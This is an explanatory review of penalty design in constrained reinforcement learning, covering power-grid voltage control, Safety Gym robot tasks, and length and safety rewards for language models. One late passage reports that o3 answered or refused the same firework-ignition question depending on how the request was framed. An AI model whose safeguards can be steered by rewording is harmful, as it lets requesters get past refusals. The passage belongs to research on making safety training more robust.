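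Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, treat the voltage range as a constraint and use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust its weight during training. They also compare cost functions for violations, because the multiplier only makes a penalty stronger or weaker. It can't stop L1 from penalising voltages inside the range.

Researchers still use the 2021 benchmark. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) describes it as a common test for power management, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all three networks to test how well algorithms cope with uncertainty.

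A newer benchmark, *PowerZooJax* (2026), has a voltage task with a wider range, from 0.94 to 1.06. On its standard test, the voltages stay within the range even with no control, so the agents can only reduce power losses. IPPO, one of the two PPO methods that did poorly in 2021, reduced losses by 3.8%, compared with 1% for droop control. With heavier loads, IPPO had 0.23 violating steps per episode, while droop control had 0.33. A version of IPPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 0.83, hardly better than the 0.93 with no control.

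L1 is the best-supported starting point for a designer who mainly wants to keep the voltage within its range, because it had the highest controllable rates in 2021 and did best in most of the 2024 experiments. If power losses matter more, the bowl and L2 are worth trying, each with several weights.

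## The Safety Gym tasks: penalties when some violations are allowed

The threshold penalties for the shelf and the satellite apply to tasks that allow no failure. Other tasks allow a few violations, so the designer needs a penalty that produces the right number of them. Researchers usually study this problem on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019, and on its 2023 successor, Safety Gymnasium.

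### Robots, hazards and a budget

In Safety Gym, a robot drives across a floor scattered with hazards. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and move. Car steers by driving its wheels at different speeds. The robot has to reach a marked area in the Goal task, press a series of buttons in Button, and move a box into a marked area in Push. Harder versions add more hazards and obstacles. The layout changes at random every episode, and the robot detects its surroundings through simulated distance sensors. Its reward rises as it approaches the goal and falls as it moves away.

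Safety Gym records violations in a separate signal, the cost, which is 1 on every step with a violation and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and continues after a violation. The usual cost budget is 25 per episode, so the robot may be in violation on 2.5% of its steps on average. As with the speeding cars, a single episode can exceed the budget as long as the average doesn't.

Safety Gymnasium adds tasks in which simulated robots such as Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah run under a speed limit. The robots are rewarded for moving forwards, so the movement that earns the most reward also causes the violations.

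### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The standard method subtracts a penalty of λ for each violation and adjusts λ during training. This λ is an estimate of the task's Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of experience, the program updates it:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(average cost − budget))

The weight rises while the robot exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. Belouadah and colleagues start with λ = 0.001 and use a rate η of 0.035. Suppose the robot's average cost is 60 in the first batch, 45 in the second and 30 in the third:

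| Batch | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +1.225 | 1.226 |
| 2 | 45 | +0.700 | 1.926 |
| 3 | 30 | +0.175 | 2.101 |

During the first batch, the penalty for 60 violations totals only 0.06 points, so the robot has almost no reason to avoid them. Suppose a weight λ of 1.2 would keep the cost at exactly 25. The program reaches that weight after one update but keeps raising λ while the cost is above 25. By the time the cost is close to 25, the penalty is 75% larger than necessary.

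The cost then drops too far. If it falls to 15, each update lowers λ by only 0.35, so λ takes three updates to get below 1.2, and the robot gives up reward in the meantime. Once λ is too low, violations increase and the cycle starts again. The weight λ reacts late because it adds up all past differences from the budget, so a few batches within the budget don't cancel a long period of excess.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how long the robots took to get back within the budget after exceeding it. With PPO and a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag), recovery took an average of 7.1 epochs for Point in the Goal task (PointGoal), 11.8 for Car in the Button task (CarButton) and 26.3 for HalfCheetah. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so recovery in PointGoal took about 142 episodes.

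A higher rate η would make λ react faster but also overshoot further. CPPO-PID addresses this with a technique from control engineering. It adds two terms to the update, one proportional to the current excess and the other to how fast the excess is growing. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, this shortened recovery on HalfCheetah to 9.3 epochs, but recovery on CarButton still took 12.3. On PointGoal, CPPO-PID's return was only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lag.

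### A reproduction with a different multiplier

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor, 2019) subtracts each step's weighted cost from its reward, giving r − λ·c, where λ is the weight and c is the cost. The critic learns from this combined reward, so its estimates can give the agent early warning of a violation.

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduces RCPO with PPO on HalfCheetah. The limit applied to the average torque of the robot's motors, so the cost was graded at every step. The post compares an adjustable penalty weight λ with several fixed values. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and stood still. At 0 or 0.00001, it ran but moved so hectically that it tumbled. With the adjustable weight, it ran forwards smoothly and stayed within the limit.

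The useful range of λ was very different from that in the original study. In the original, a λ of 0.1 was enough to stop the robot from earning reward, with a return of −0.4 and an average torque of 0.14. In the reproduction, a λ of 1 still gave a return of about 1,500 and a torque of 0.39. The team suspects that PPO's limit on the size of each policy update weakened the penalty's effect, so they raised the multiplier's learning rate above the policy's. However, the theory behind RCPO assumes that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy.

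The code in the post also doesn't match the formula, which correctly subtracts the torque limit from the average torque. The code subtracts λ instead, which would move λ towards the average torque whatever the limit was. This may only be a mistake in the published excerpt. But if the experiments used the same line, the good result came from a moderate weight and is little evidence of whether the adjustment works.

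### When no penalty gives the right policy

A penalty per violation can fail to produce the policy the designer wants, even with unlimited training and no delay. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state task that has a discount factor of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if the agent makes only one decision. A risky move earns 1 point now and leads to failure on the next step, while the safe move earns nothing. The agent takes the risky move with probability q, so its expected reward is q. Failure comes one step later, so its discounted cost is 0.1·q. With a failure penalty p, the return is

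q − 0.1·p·q = q·(1 − 0.1·p)

If p is below 10, the best choice is q = 1, which has a cost of 0.1, ten times the budget. If p is above 10, the best choice is q = 0, which uses none of the budget. If p is exactly 10, the return is 0 for every q. The designer wants a policy that takes the risk 10% of the time (q = 0.1), which uses the budget exactly, but no value of p makes that policy better than all the others.

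An adjustable weight would swing above and below 10. The agent would move towards always taking the risk when the weight was below 10, and towards never taking it when the weight was above 10. The cost might average 0.01 over all of training, but the final policy would depend on when training stopped. The Safety Gym tasks are less extreme, since a robot can usually choose among many routes with slightly different risks.

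The designer can avoid the tie by penalising the expected total cost only where it exceeds the budget. The objective is then

q − w·max(0, 0.1·q − 0.01)

A penalty on the excess is zero up to the budget, q = 0.1, so the return rises with q up to that point. The penalty has a corner there, and above it any weight w over 10 makes the return fall, so q = 0.1 is the only maximum. A penalty on each violation grows in proportion to q, as the reward does, and at p = 10 the two cancel for every q.

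### Near a hazard or near the budget

A graded penalty on these tasks can depend on how near the robot is to a hazard, or on how near its total cost is to the budget. These are different quantities, though research papers often describe both as "approaching the constraint boundary". A robot that passes close to hazards throughout an episode without touching any has a cost of 0. Another robot can be on empty floor while its average cost is 24.

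*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates its penalty with a robot that can take a short, risky path past a pond or a longer path further from the water. But the penalty depends on the expected total cost. If the short path hardly ever leads into the water, that cost stays near zero, and the penalty gives the robot almost no incentive to take the longer path.

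If the designer adds a penalty to the cost for being near a hazard, a robot can use up its budget without a single violation. An extra cost of 0.1 for every step near a hazard, for example, would use up a budget of 25 in 250 such steps. The designer would have to choose a new budget, and it would no longer be clear how many real violations that budget allowed.

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by refunding the extra cost when the robot moves away. They describe each limit with a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a small number of states as events happen. For Safety Gym, the events are the strongest hazard reading from the robot's sensors, sorted into ten levels, and contact with a hazard counts as a violation. The sparse cost, which is zero except at violations, becomes a dense one:

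dense cost = sparse cost + β·(γ·Φ(new state) − Φ(old state))

This is the potential-based shaping from the lava grid, applied to the cost instead of the reward. The potential Φ depends on the expected number of steps until the next violation:

Φ = (1/2)^(expected steps ÷ baseline)

The program estimates the expected number of steps from recent episodes. The baseline is the episode length divided by the budget, or 1,000/25 = 40 steps. A state has a potential of 0.25 if the robot will probably violate the limit in 80 steps, 0.5 if in 40 steps, and 0.84 if in 10 steps. With β = 1 and almost no discounting, moving from the 80-step state to the 40-step state adds 0.25 to the cost, and moving back subtracts 0.25. Over a whole episode, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the difference between the last potential and the first, which is never more than 1. A budget of 25 therefore still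 allows about 25 violating steps.

Quint and colleagues found that the dense cost raised the return at a given level of cost only when the penalty weight was small, where return and cost were both high. It didn't help the more careful agents trained with larger penalty weights.

Giving the agent the automaton's state as an extra input worked more reliably. This tells the robot how near it is to a violation without charging it anything. The table compares PPO-Lag with and without this input, as shares of the values for an agent trained without constraints:

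| Task | Return with input | Return without | Violations with input | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 75% | 92% | 43% | 93% |
| Point, Push 1 | 55% | 69% | 4% | 50% |
| Point, Push 2 | 94% | 67% | 17% | 30% |
| Car, Goal 1 | 83% | 80% | 30% | 48% |
| Car, Button 2 | 3% | 1% | 15% | 1% |

Violations fell on nine of the twelve tasks, but the robots also earned more reward on only four of those. Since the figures are averages over the last 25 episodes of training, small differences mean little. The robot's sensors already measured the distance to hazards, so the input mostly repeated information it had in a simpler form.

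### Penalties that start before the budget

Several methods instead penalise a policy as its expected total cost nears the budget. Let g be the expected cost minus the budget, so g is negative when the policy is under budget. The last column of the table gives the best probability of taking the risky move in the two-state task under each penalty. The best probability the budget permits is 10%.

| Method | Penalty | Settings | Risky move |
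|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | κ·max(0, g) | κ = 20 | 10% |
| Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) | −(1/t)·ln(−g) | t = 20 | 5% |
| Incrementally penalised PPO (IP3O) | η·CELU(g) | η = 20, α = 0.005 | 6.5% |
| Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | The same as IPO up to g = −1/τ², then a straight line with slope τ | τ = 20 | 5% |

P3O, the penalised PPO of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, raises its penalty weight from 0 to κ as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the budget. The weight is κ however small the excess, so it alternates between 0 and κ when a robot is close to the budget.

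IPO, which Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu introduced in 2020, uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that is infinite at the budget, so in theory a policy can never exceed it. In practice, the program only estimates the cost from a batch of episodes and then takes a step of limited size, so the next policy can exceed the budget, where the logarithm is undefined. IPO exceeded the budget in most of the tests described below.

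IP3O (2025) uses the CELU curve, which gives the agent a small, limited bonus for staying within the budget. The paper presents this as an improvement on IPO and P3O, which it says penalise only after a violation. P3O does, but IPO's barrier acts throughout the permitted region.

The setting α determines how early IP3O's penalty starts. Within the budget, the penalty's slope is η·e^(g/α). For the speed-limit tasks, α was 0.5. If costs count violating steps, the slope is 14% of its full value at a cost of 24 and almost zero at 20. For the Safety Gymnasium tasks, α was 0.1, so even at 24 the slope is less than 0.01% of its full value. With this setting, IP3O's penalty is almost the same as P3O's.

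The results fit this calculation. On the Goal and Button tasks, with a budget of 25, the paper reports frequent violations and high returns, and attributes both to the low α. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, an α of 0.1 also led to more reward and frequent violations. An α of 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and larger values hardly improved compliance. On a third set of tasks, the method used an α of 1 and had the fewest violations of the methods compared, but slightly less reward. The paper gives these results only as graphs.

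### A barrier with a straight extension

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves the barrier's main problem by replacing its last part with a straight line that continues past the budget, so the penalty is defined for every policy. The line has slope τ and starts where the barrier's slope is also τ. A larger τ makes the line steeper and moves this starting point closer to the budget. If τ is below the true Lagrange multiplier, the line is too shallow to stop the agent from exceeding the budget. In the two-state task, for example, the agent always takes the risk when τ is 5.

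The Lagrangian method can penalize an agent whose total cost is within the budget. After a period of excess, λ stays positive for some time, and the agent loses λ for each violation even if its total cost is already back within the budget. Yang and colleagues argue that the method applies no penalty until the agent exceeds the budget, but this is true only when λ is 0. The method differs from the barrier in that λ depends on past costs, while the barrier's slope depends on the current cost.

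They tested the method on four robots with speed limits. Each budget was half the cost that a robot incurred when trained without constraints, so these robots could exceed their speed limits on hundreds of steps per episode. The table gives return and cost, averaged over six runs. TRPO-Lag is TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and APPO is a variant of PPO-Lag that adds a quadratic penalty.

| Robot (budget) | Proactive | TRPO-Lag | APPO | IPO |
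|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,150 / 249 | 1,096 / 247 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 | 2,798 / 336 | 3,138 / 344 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,469 / 460 | 3,966 / 505 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,373 / 449 | 3,835 / 476 |

The new method stayed 3–6% below the budget on every robot and had the highest return of the methods that stayed within budget. IPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah, but by breaking the limit more often. The new method's costs varied much less between runs than TRPO-Lag's, though not less than APPO's. On HalfCheetah, the margin of error was 16 for the new method, 294 for TRPO-Lag and 4 for APPO.

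The comparison with TRPO-Lag can't separate the effect of the early penalty from that of a bonus in Yang and colleagues' method, though they treat it as a test of the penalty. When the policy is near the budget, the agent gets this bonus for actions that strongly affect the cost. The formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost a great deal earns the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

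Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, use another curve that starts just before the budget, the softplus function:

penalty = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(β·g))

The curve is close to zero well within the budget and close to a straight line well beyond it. At the budget, it equals 0.69/β. A smaller β makes the penalty start earlier, and Dey and colleagues search for a suitable value by repeatedly halving the range. They also start with a low penalty weight and adjust it with the same kind of update as a Lagrange multiplier, so the weight changes late even though the penalty starts early.

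### Multiplying the reward

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, scale the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. At each step the program adds the violations so far in the episode to a critic's estimate of those still to come. If this total is C and the budget is d, the program multiplies the reward by

f = [1 − b^(C − d)] · b^d/(b^d − 1)

The second factor is practically 1 for a budget of 25. With the base b = 3 that they used, the multiplier is:

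| Expected total cost | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward multiplied by | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −26 |

The robot keeps almost its full reward until it is within two or three violations of the budget of 25. Once it exceeds the budget, every positive reward becomes negative. The method evaluates each episode separately, so an episode with few violations can't offset one with many.

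The penalty only works as intended if the reward is positive. In the Safety Gym tasks, the robot loses reward when it moves away from its goal. If it expects to exceed the budget by one violation, a reward of −0.01 for moving away becomes +0.02, and if it expects 28 violations in total, the reward becomes +0.26. Once the robot expects to exceed the budget, it therefore gains reward by moving away from its goal, and the gain grows with the number of violations it expects. The termination method for the four-legged robot had a similar weakness with negative rewards. Zhang and Guo describe the penalty as effective when the original reward is positive and don't discuss the opposite case.

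The method still did well in Zhang and Guo's tests on six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each. The cost stayed close to 25, and the robots earned more reward than with PPO-Lag, which also kept roughly to the budget. Most robots probably stayed in the range where the multiplier is positive. Zhang and Guo started with a budget of 50 and lowered it to 25 over the first 50 epochs, much as Kim and colleagues moved the limits for their walking robots. Part of the method's success comes from this lenient start. Without it, the robots learned more slowly on an easy task and earned much less reward on a hard one.

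### Correcting an excess faster

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds a correction that acts only when the policy exceeds the budget. The penalty is

λ·g + (α/2)·max(0, g)²/‖∇g‖²

where ‖∇g‖ measures how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. The program calculates this steepness before each round of updates and then treats it as a constant.

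Suppose the cost is 35, which is 10 over the budget, and the steepness is 5. The smallest parameter change that would bring the cost back to the budget is then 10/5 = 2. With α = 0.3, the correction's target change is 30% of that, or 0.6, which would lower the cost by about 3. If the steepness is 50, the target change is only 0.06, which would also lower the cost by about 3. An ordinary quadratic penalty would make the reduction 100 times larger in the second case than in the first, and might overshoot badly.

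The correction raises the effective weight as soon as the robot exceeds the budget and disappears once the robot is back within it, so λ itself can change more slowly. Belouadah and colleagues compared it with PPO-Lag and APPO. When λ is positive, APPO's quadratic penalty starts before the cost reaches the budget, at g = −λ/σ, where g is the cost minus the budget and σ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.2, it starts at a cost of 15, which is 10 below the budget.

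| Task | Epochs to recover: PPO-Lag | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

APPO recovered nearly as fast as CSPO on most of these tasks, and faster on HalfCheetah. This suggests that more of the improvement over PPO-Lag comes from having a quadratic term than from adapting that term to the steepness. The methods that recovered faster didn't always exceed the budget less often. On PointGoal, CSPO exceeded it 66 times, PPO-Lag 112 times and APPO 116 times. On PointButton, PPO-Lag exceeded it the fewest times, 83 compared with 104 for CSPO.

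Belouadah and colleagues note that the steepness is hard to estimate when violations are rare or the cost changes abruptly, so they limit and smooth the estimate. They also set α to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for running tasks.

### The same tasks in two studies

Two studies tested several of these methods on the same four combinations of robot and task, with a budget of 25. Belouadah and colleagues report return and cost over the last 100 epochs of training, from five runs:

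| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 0.5 / 25.8 |
| IPO | 23.4 / 27.5 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 1.1 / 34.7 |
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 0.9 / 33.3 |

Dey and colleagues trained three times for each method and then tested the policies in 128 episodes:

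| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2BPO | 12 / 27 | 15 / 22 | 3.8 / 24 | −0.2 / 24 |
| P3O | 6.2 / 28 | 10 / 19 | 1.1 / 17 | −1.9 / 23 |
| PPO-Lag | 15 / 20 | 14 / 21 | 4.2 / 26 | 0.7 / 41 |
| IPO | 22 / 37 | 24 / 42 | 12 / 77 | 6.6 / 143 |
| CPO | 24 / 36 | 32 / 43 | 8.2 / 47 | 4.6 / 76 |

The same method can perform very differently in the two studies. PPO-Lag's return on CarGoal was 27.7 in one and 14 in the other. APPO, which isn't in the tables, got 23.1 and 6.4 on PointGoal. These gaps are much larger than most differences between methods within a study, so the settings or the version of the tasks must affect returns a lot. P2BPO's return of 12 and CSPO's 23.8 therefore don't show that CSPO is better.

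Within each study, the barrier method IPO exceeded the budget on all four tasks, although its penalty starts the earliest. CSPO starts correcting only after the budget is exceeded, yet it stayed within the budget on all four. P2BPO's penalty starts slightly before the budget is reached, and it stayed within the budget on three. An early penalty therefore doesn't ensure compliance. The penalty's strength just past the budget seems to matter at least as much, and the barrier is undefined there.

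P3O stayed within the budget on three of the four tasks but earned the least reward of these five methods on every task. A large fixed penalty weight may have made the robots too cautious. P2BPO has a similar penalty curve with an adjustable weight and earned more reward on every task. The two methods differ in both the shape and the weight of the penalty, so comparing them can't show which difference helped.

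### Simple penalties against constrained updates

The original Safety Gym benchmark compared Lagrangian penalties with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method from 2017. CPO doesn't need the designer to set a penalty weight. Before each update, it estimates how the reward and the cost would change and looks for the best small step that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. If there is no such step, it only reduces the cost. Despite its stronger theoretical guarantees, CPO was worse than the simple penalties at staying within the budget in these tests.

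Later results on the navigation tasks mostly agree. CPO's cost was 36 to 76 in Dey and colleagues' tests, and Zhang and Guo also found that it greatly exceeded the budget. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, CPO came closer to the budget, at 25.0 to 33.3, but PPO-Lag still had a lower cost on all four tasks. CPO predicts how each update will change the cost, using a linear approximation based on a limited batch of episodes. If the prediction is too low, an update that was expected to stay within the budget can exceed it. A multiplier changes with the cost the robot actually incurs, so it eventually corrects such errors.

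The simple penalties that did well in the benchmark were adjustable, so the result doesn't mean that any fixed penalty will meet a budget. The result also doesn't apply to a budget of zero, where both CPO and the Lagrangian method often failed in *ROSARL*'s tests.

The speed-limit tasks suit CPO better. Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 3,056 and a cost of 19.6 for CPO on Ant, compared with 3,134 and 24.3 for PPO-Lag. On Humanoid, CPO earned 6,213 with a cost of 18.3, while PPO-Lag earned 6,415 with a cost of 25.5, slightly over the budget. A small change in a running robot's policy usually changes its speed only slightly, but a small change in a route can take a robot into a hazard. This may make CPO's predictions more accurate on the running tasks, although CPO still exceeded the budget on Hopper, with a cost of 28.1.

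## Language models: length limits and graded safety scores

A language model usually finishes its answer before it receives any reward, so a penalty for breaking a rule applies to the whole answer. A program can check a length limit by counting, but developers need a second model to judge whether an answer breaks a rule against harmful content.

### Learning from a group of answers

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that works without a critic. The program samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

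advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less. The group mean takes the place of the baseline in REINFORCE.

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt break a rule, and each scores −1. The mean is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this prompt. If the scores reflect how badly each answer breaks the rule, the group might look like this:

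| Score | −1.0 (two answers) | −0.9 | −0.8 (two answers) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −1.18 | −0.71 | −0.24 | +0.71 | +1.18 | +1.65 |

All eight answers still break the rule, but the model now shifts towards the mildest violations.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of a penalty irrelevant when the penalty is the only thing that differs within a group. If seven answers score −1 and the eighth scores −0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored +1. A tiny error in the scores can therefore cause a full-sized update.

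### The length limit in DAPO

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning. They sampled 16 answers per problem and gave each a score of 1 if its final result was correct and −1 otherwise. They stopped any answer that reached 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words).

An answer that reaches this limit breaks off before its final result, so by default it receives a penalty. This adds noise because answer length varies by chance. Suppose the model uses the same sound method twice, and one attempt finishes after 20,400 tokens while the other would need 20,600. The first scores 1 and the second −1. Training then makes every step of the second attempt less likely, including the sound steps it shares with the first.

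A cut-off on answer length pushes a model to write less, even without a separate length penalty. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers reached the 3,072-token limit at the start of training. The automatic checker couldn't reliably reward useful reasoning in those answers, and the model gradually produced fewer such answers.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off answers out of the update. Soft overlong punishment instead adds a graded penalty to the score:

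- up to 16,384 tokens, 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096
- beyond 20,480 tokens, −1

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,000 | −0.88 | 0.12 | −1.88 |

The penalty starts at 80% of the limit, much as the humanoid's started at 70%. A completed correct answer never scores below 0, so it always scores higher than a wrong one, however short the wrong one is. Even with this penalty, an otherwise correct answer loses 2 points (from about 0 to −2) if the limit cuts it off just before the result. But the penalty trains the model to finish earlier, so fewer answers come close to the limit.

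### Ignoring long answers or grading them

Yu and colleagues report how accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose as they added their techniques:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + Overlong filtering | 36% |
| + Clip-higher (lets improbable tokens gain probability faster) | 38% |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41% |
| + Token-level loss (gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more) | 42% |
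| + Dynamic sampling (replaces problems whose answers are all right or all wrong) | 50% |

Ignoring cut-off answers raised accuracy by 6 points, twice the gain from the graded penalty added later. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing a misleading penalty. The order of the steps affects these figures, because an earlier change has more errors left to fix.

The final system used the penalty without overlong filtering, although the table also suggests that it used both. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a reproduction guide by two members of the DAPO team, explains that most of the experiments, including the best one, omitted the filter because the two techniques overlap. It's unclear whether the run that scored 41% kept the filter, so its 3 extra points could be the gain from using both techniques or from replacing the filter with the penalty.

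The guide also lists reproduction runs, whose results differ from the original ones by 2 to 8 points:

| Version | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAPO | 50% | 52% |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42% | 50% |
| Without dynamic sampling or token-level loss | 41% | 44% |

Dynamic sampling added 8 points in the original and 2 in the reproduction, while token-level loss added 1 point in the original and 6 in the reproduction. The runs used different software versions and partly different hardware. The guide lists no run without the length penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty's 3-point gain would reappear.

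Filtering out overlong answers removes the noise but gives the model no reason to finish in time. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze (2026) argues that filtering makes training differ from real use, because users receive the overlong answers too.

### When a hard cut-off works as well

The graded penalty lowered accuracy in another experiment. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a simple recipe with a hard limit of about 15,000 tokens and no length penalty. Its answers still shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. When they added DAPO's penalty over the last 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 1.2–1.4 to about 0.5–0.6. He and colleagues think the penalty made the model settle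 on short answers before it had learned which methods worked.

A penalty on the last 4,000 tokens matters even when the average answer is far shorter, probably because a few answers are long enough to trigger it. In *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, the average answer stayed well below the penalty's onset of 2,048 tokens for almost the whole run, so the penalty acted only on the few longest answers. Without the penalty, between 0.16% and 0.74% of answers hit the limit, and the average length also rose. Such rare cases still affect training under GRPO, because one overlong answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 if the answers are otherwise equal.

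*MedPsy* also describes a failure on problems the model never solved. All answers to such a problem are wrong, so their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Longer training on these problems shortened the answers and lowered accuracy. DAPO's dynamic sampling avoids this by discarding problems whose answers are all wrong.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, questioned whether the length penalty needs to be graded. They gave zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens, although their starting model wrote 7,747 on average. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. This is the sparse-signal problem again, but some of the other problems still had answers with mixed scores.

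Liu and colleagues therefore kept the hard limit and changed the training method. They used dynamic sampling and clip-higher, and divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. The model learned first from problems it could solve briefly, and then also from harder ones as its answers became shorter. Average answer length fell by 69% to 2,405 tokens, while accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 0.2 to 4.1 points.

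With this method, three length penalties more elaborate than the hard limit changed the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve the overall trade-off. The hard limit also used less compute, because generation could stop at 4,000 tokens. By contrast, the four-legged robot trained with hard termination had no successful attempts to start from.

A third option is to make the model answer before it reaches the length limit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the program interrupted the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a message that time was up. Replacing this interruption with a DAPO-style penalty did not improve results in a 16,000 GPU-hour test.

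### Where the length penalty applies

The length at which a penalty starts also affects how much accuracy the model loses. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) considers a fixed penalty λ for every token, starting with the first. Reward is then highest at the length where one more token raises expected accuracy by λ. Accuracy is still rising at that length, so the model stops too early. DAPO's penalty has this effect only on problems that need more than 16,384 tokens.

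Recent systems often penalize length only in correct answers, which also avoids *MedPsy*'s trouble with unsolved problems. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a successful answer receives no penalty for turns of up to 2,000 tokens. The penalty then rises along a curve, reaching about 0.1 at 5,000 tokens and never exceeding 0.2.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a penalty on signs of hesitation. The penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer in proportion to the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters was 0.21, compared with 0.75, which implies that the answers were also about 70% shorter. But a model can drop such words without reasoning any differently, so the word count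 alone doesn't show that it stopped repeating its reasoning.

### From refusing to answering safely

A program can measure a response's length exactly, but not its harmfulness. Developers have traditionally trained models to decide whether a request is acceptable, then answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI show how easily wording can change this decision. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition in two ways. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering calculation and refused when the request asked how to light the material from a distance.

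Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. Developers first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both lie between 0 and 1 and come from learned reward models. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or mild one. A refusal can also earn helpfulness points if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives. OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5.

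The safety score works like the factor 1 − δ in the four-legged robot's reward, since it removes a share of whatever the answer would otherwise earn. Suppose a model gives five answers to a request for restricted information:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance with some restricted detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General overview within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
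| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model can learn from the reward even if it never produces the best answer. But if every answer in a group is a severe violation, every reward is 0, and the model learns as little as it would from eight scores of −1. The earlier training on examples makes such groups less likely.

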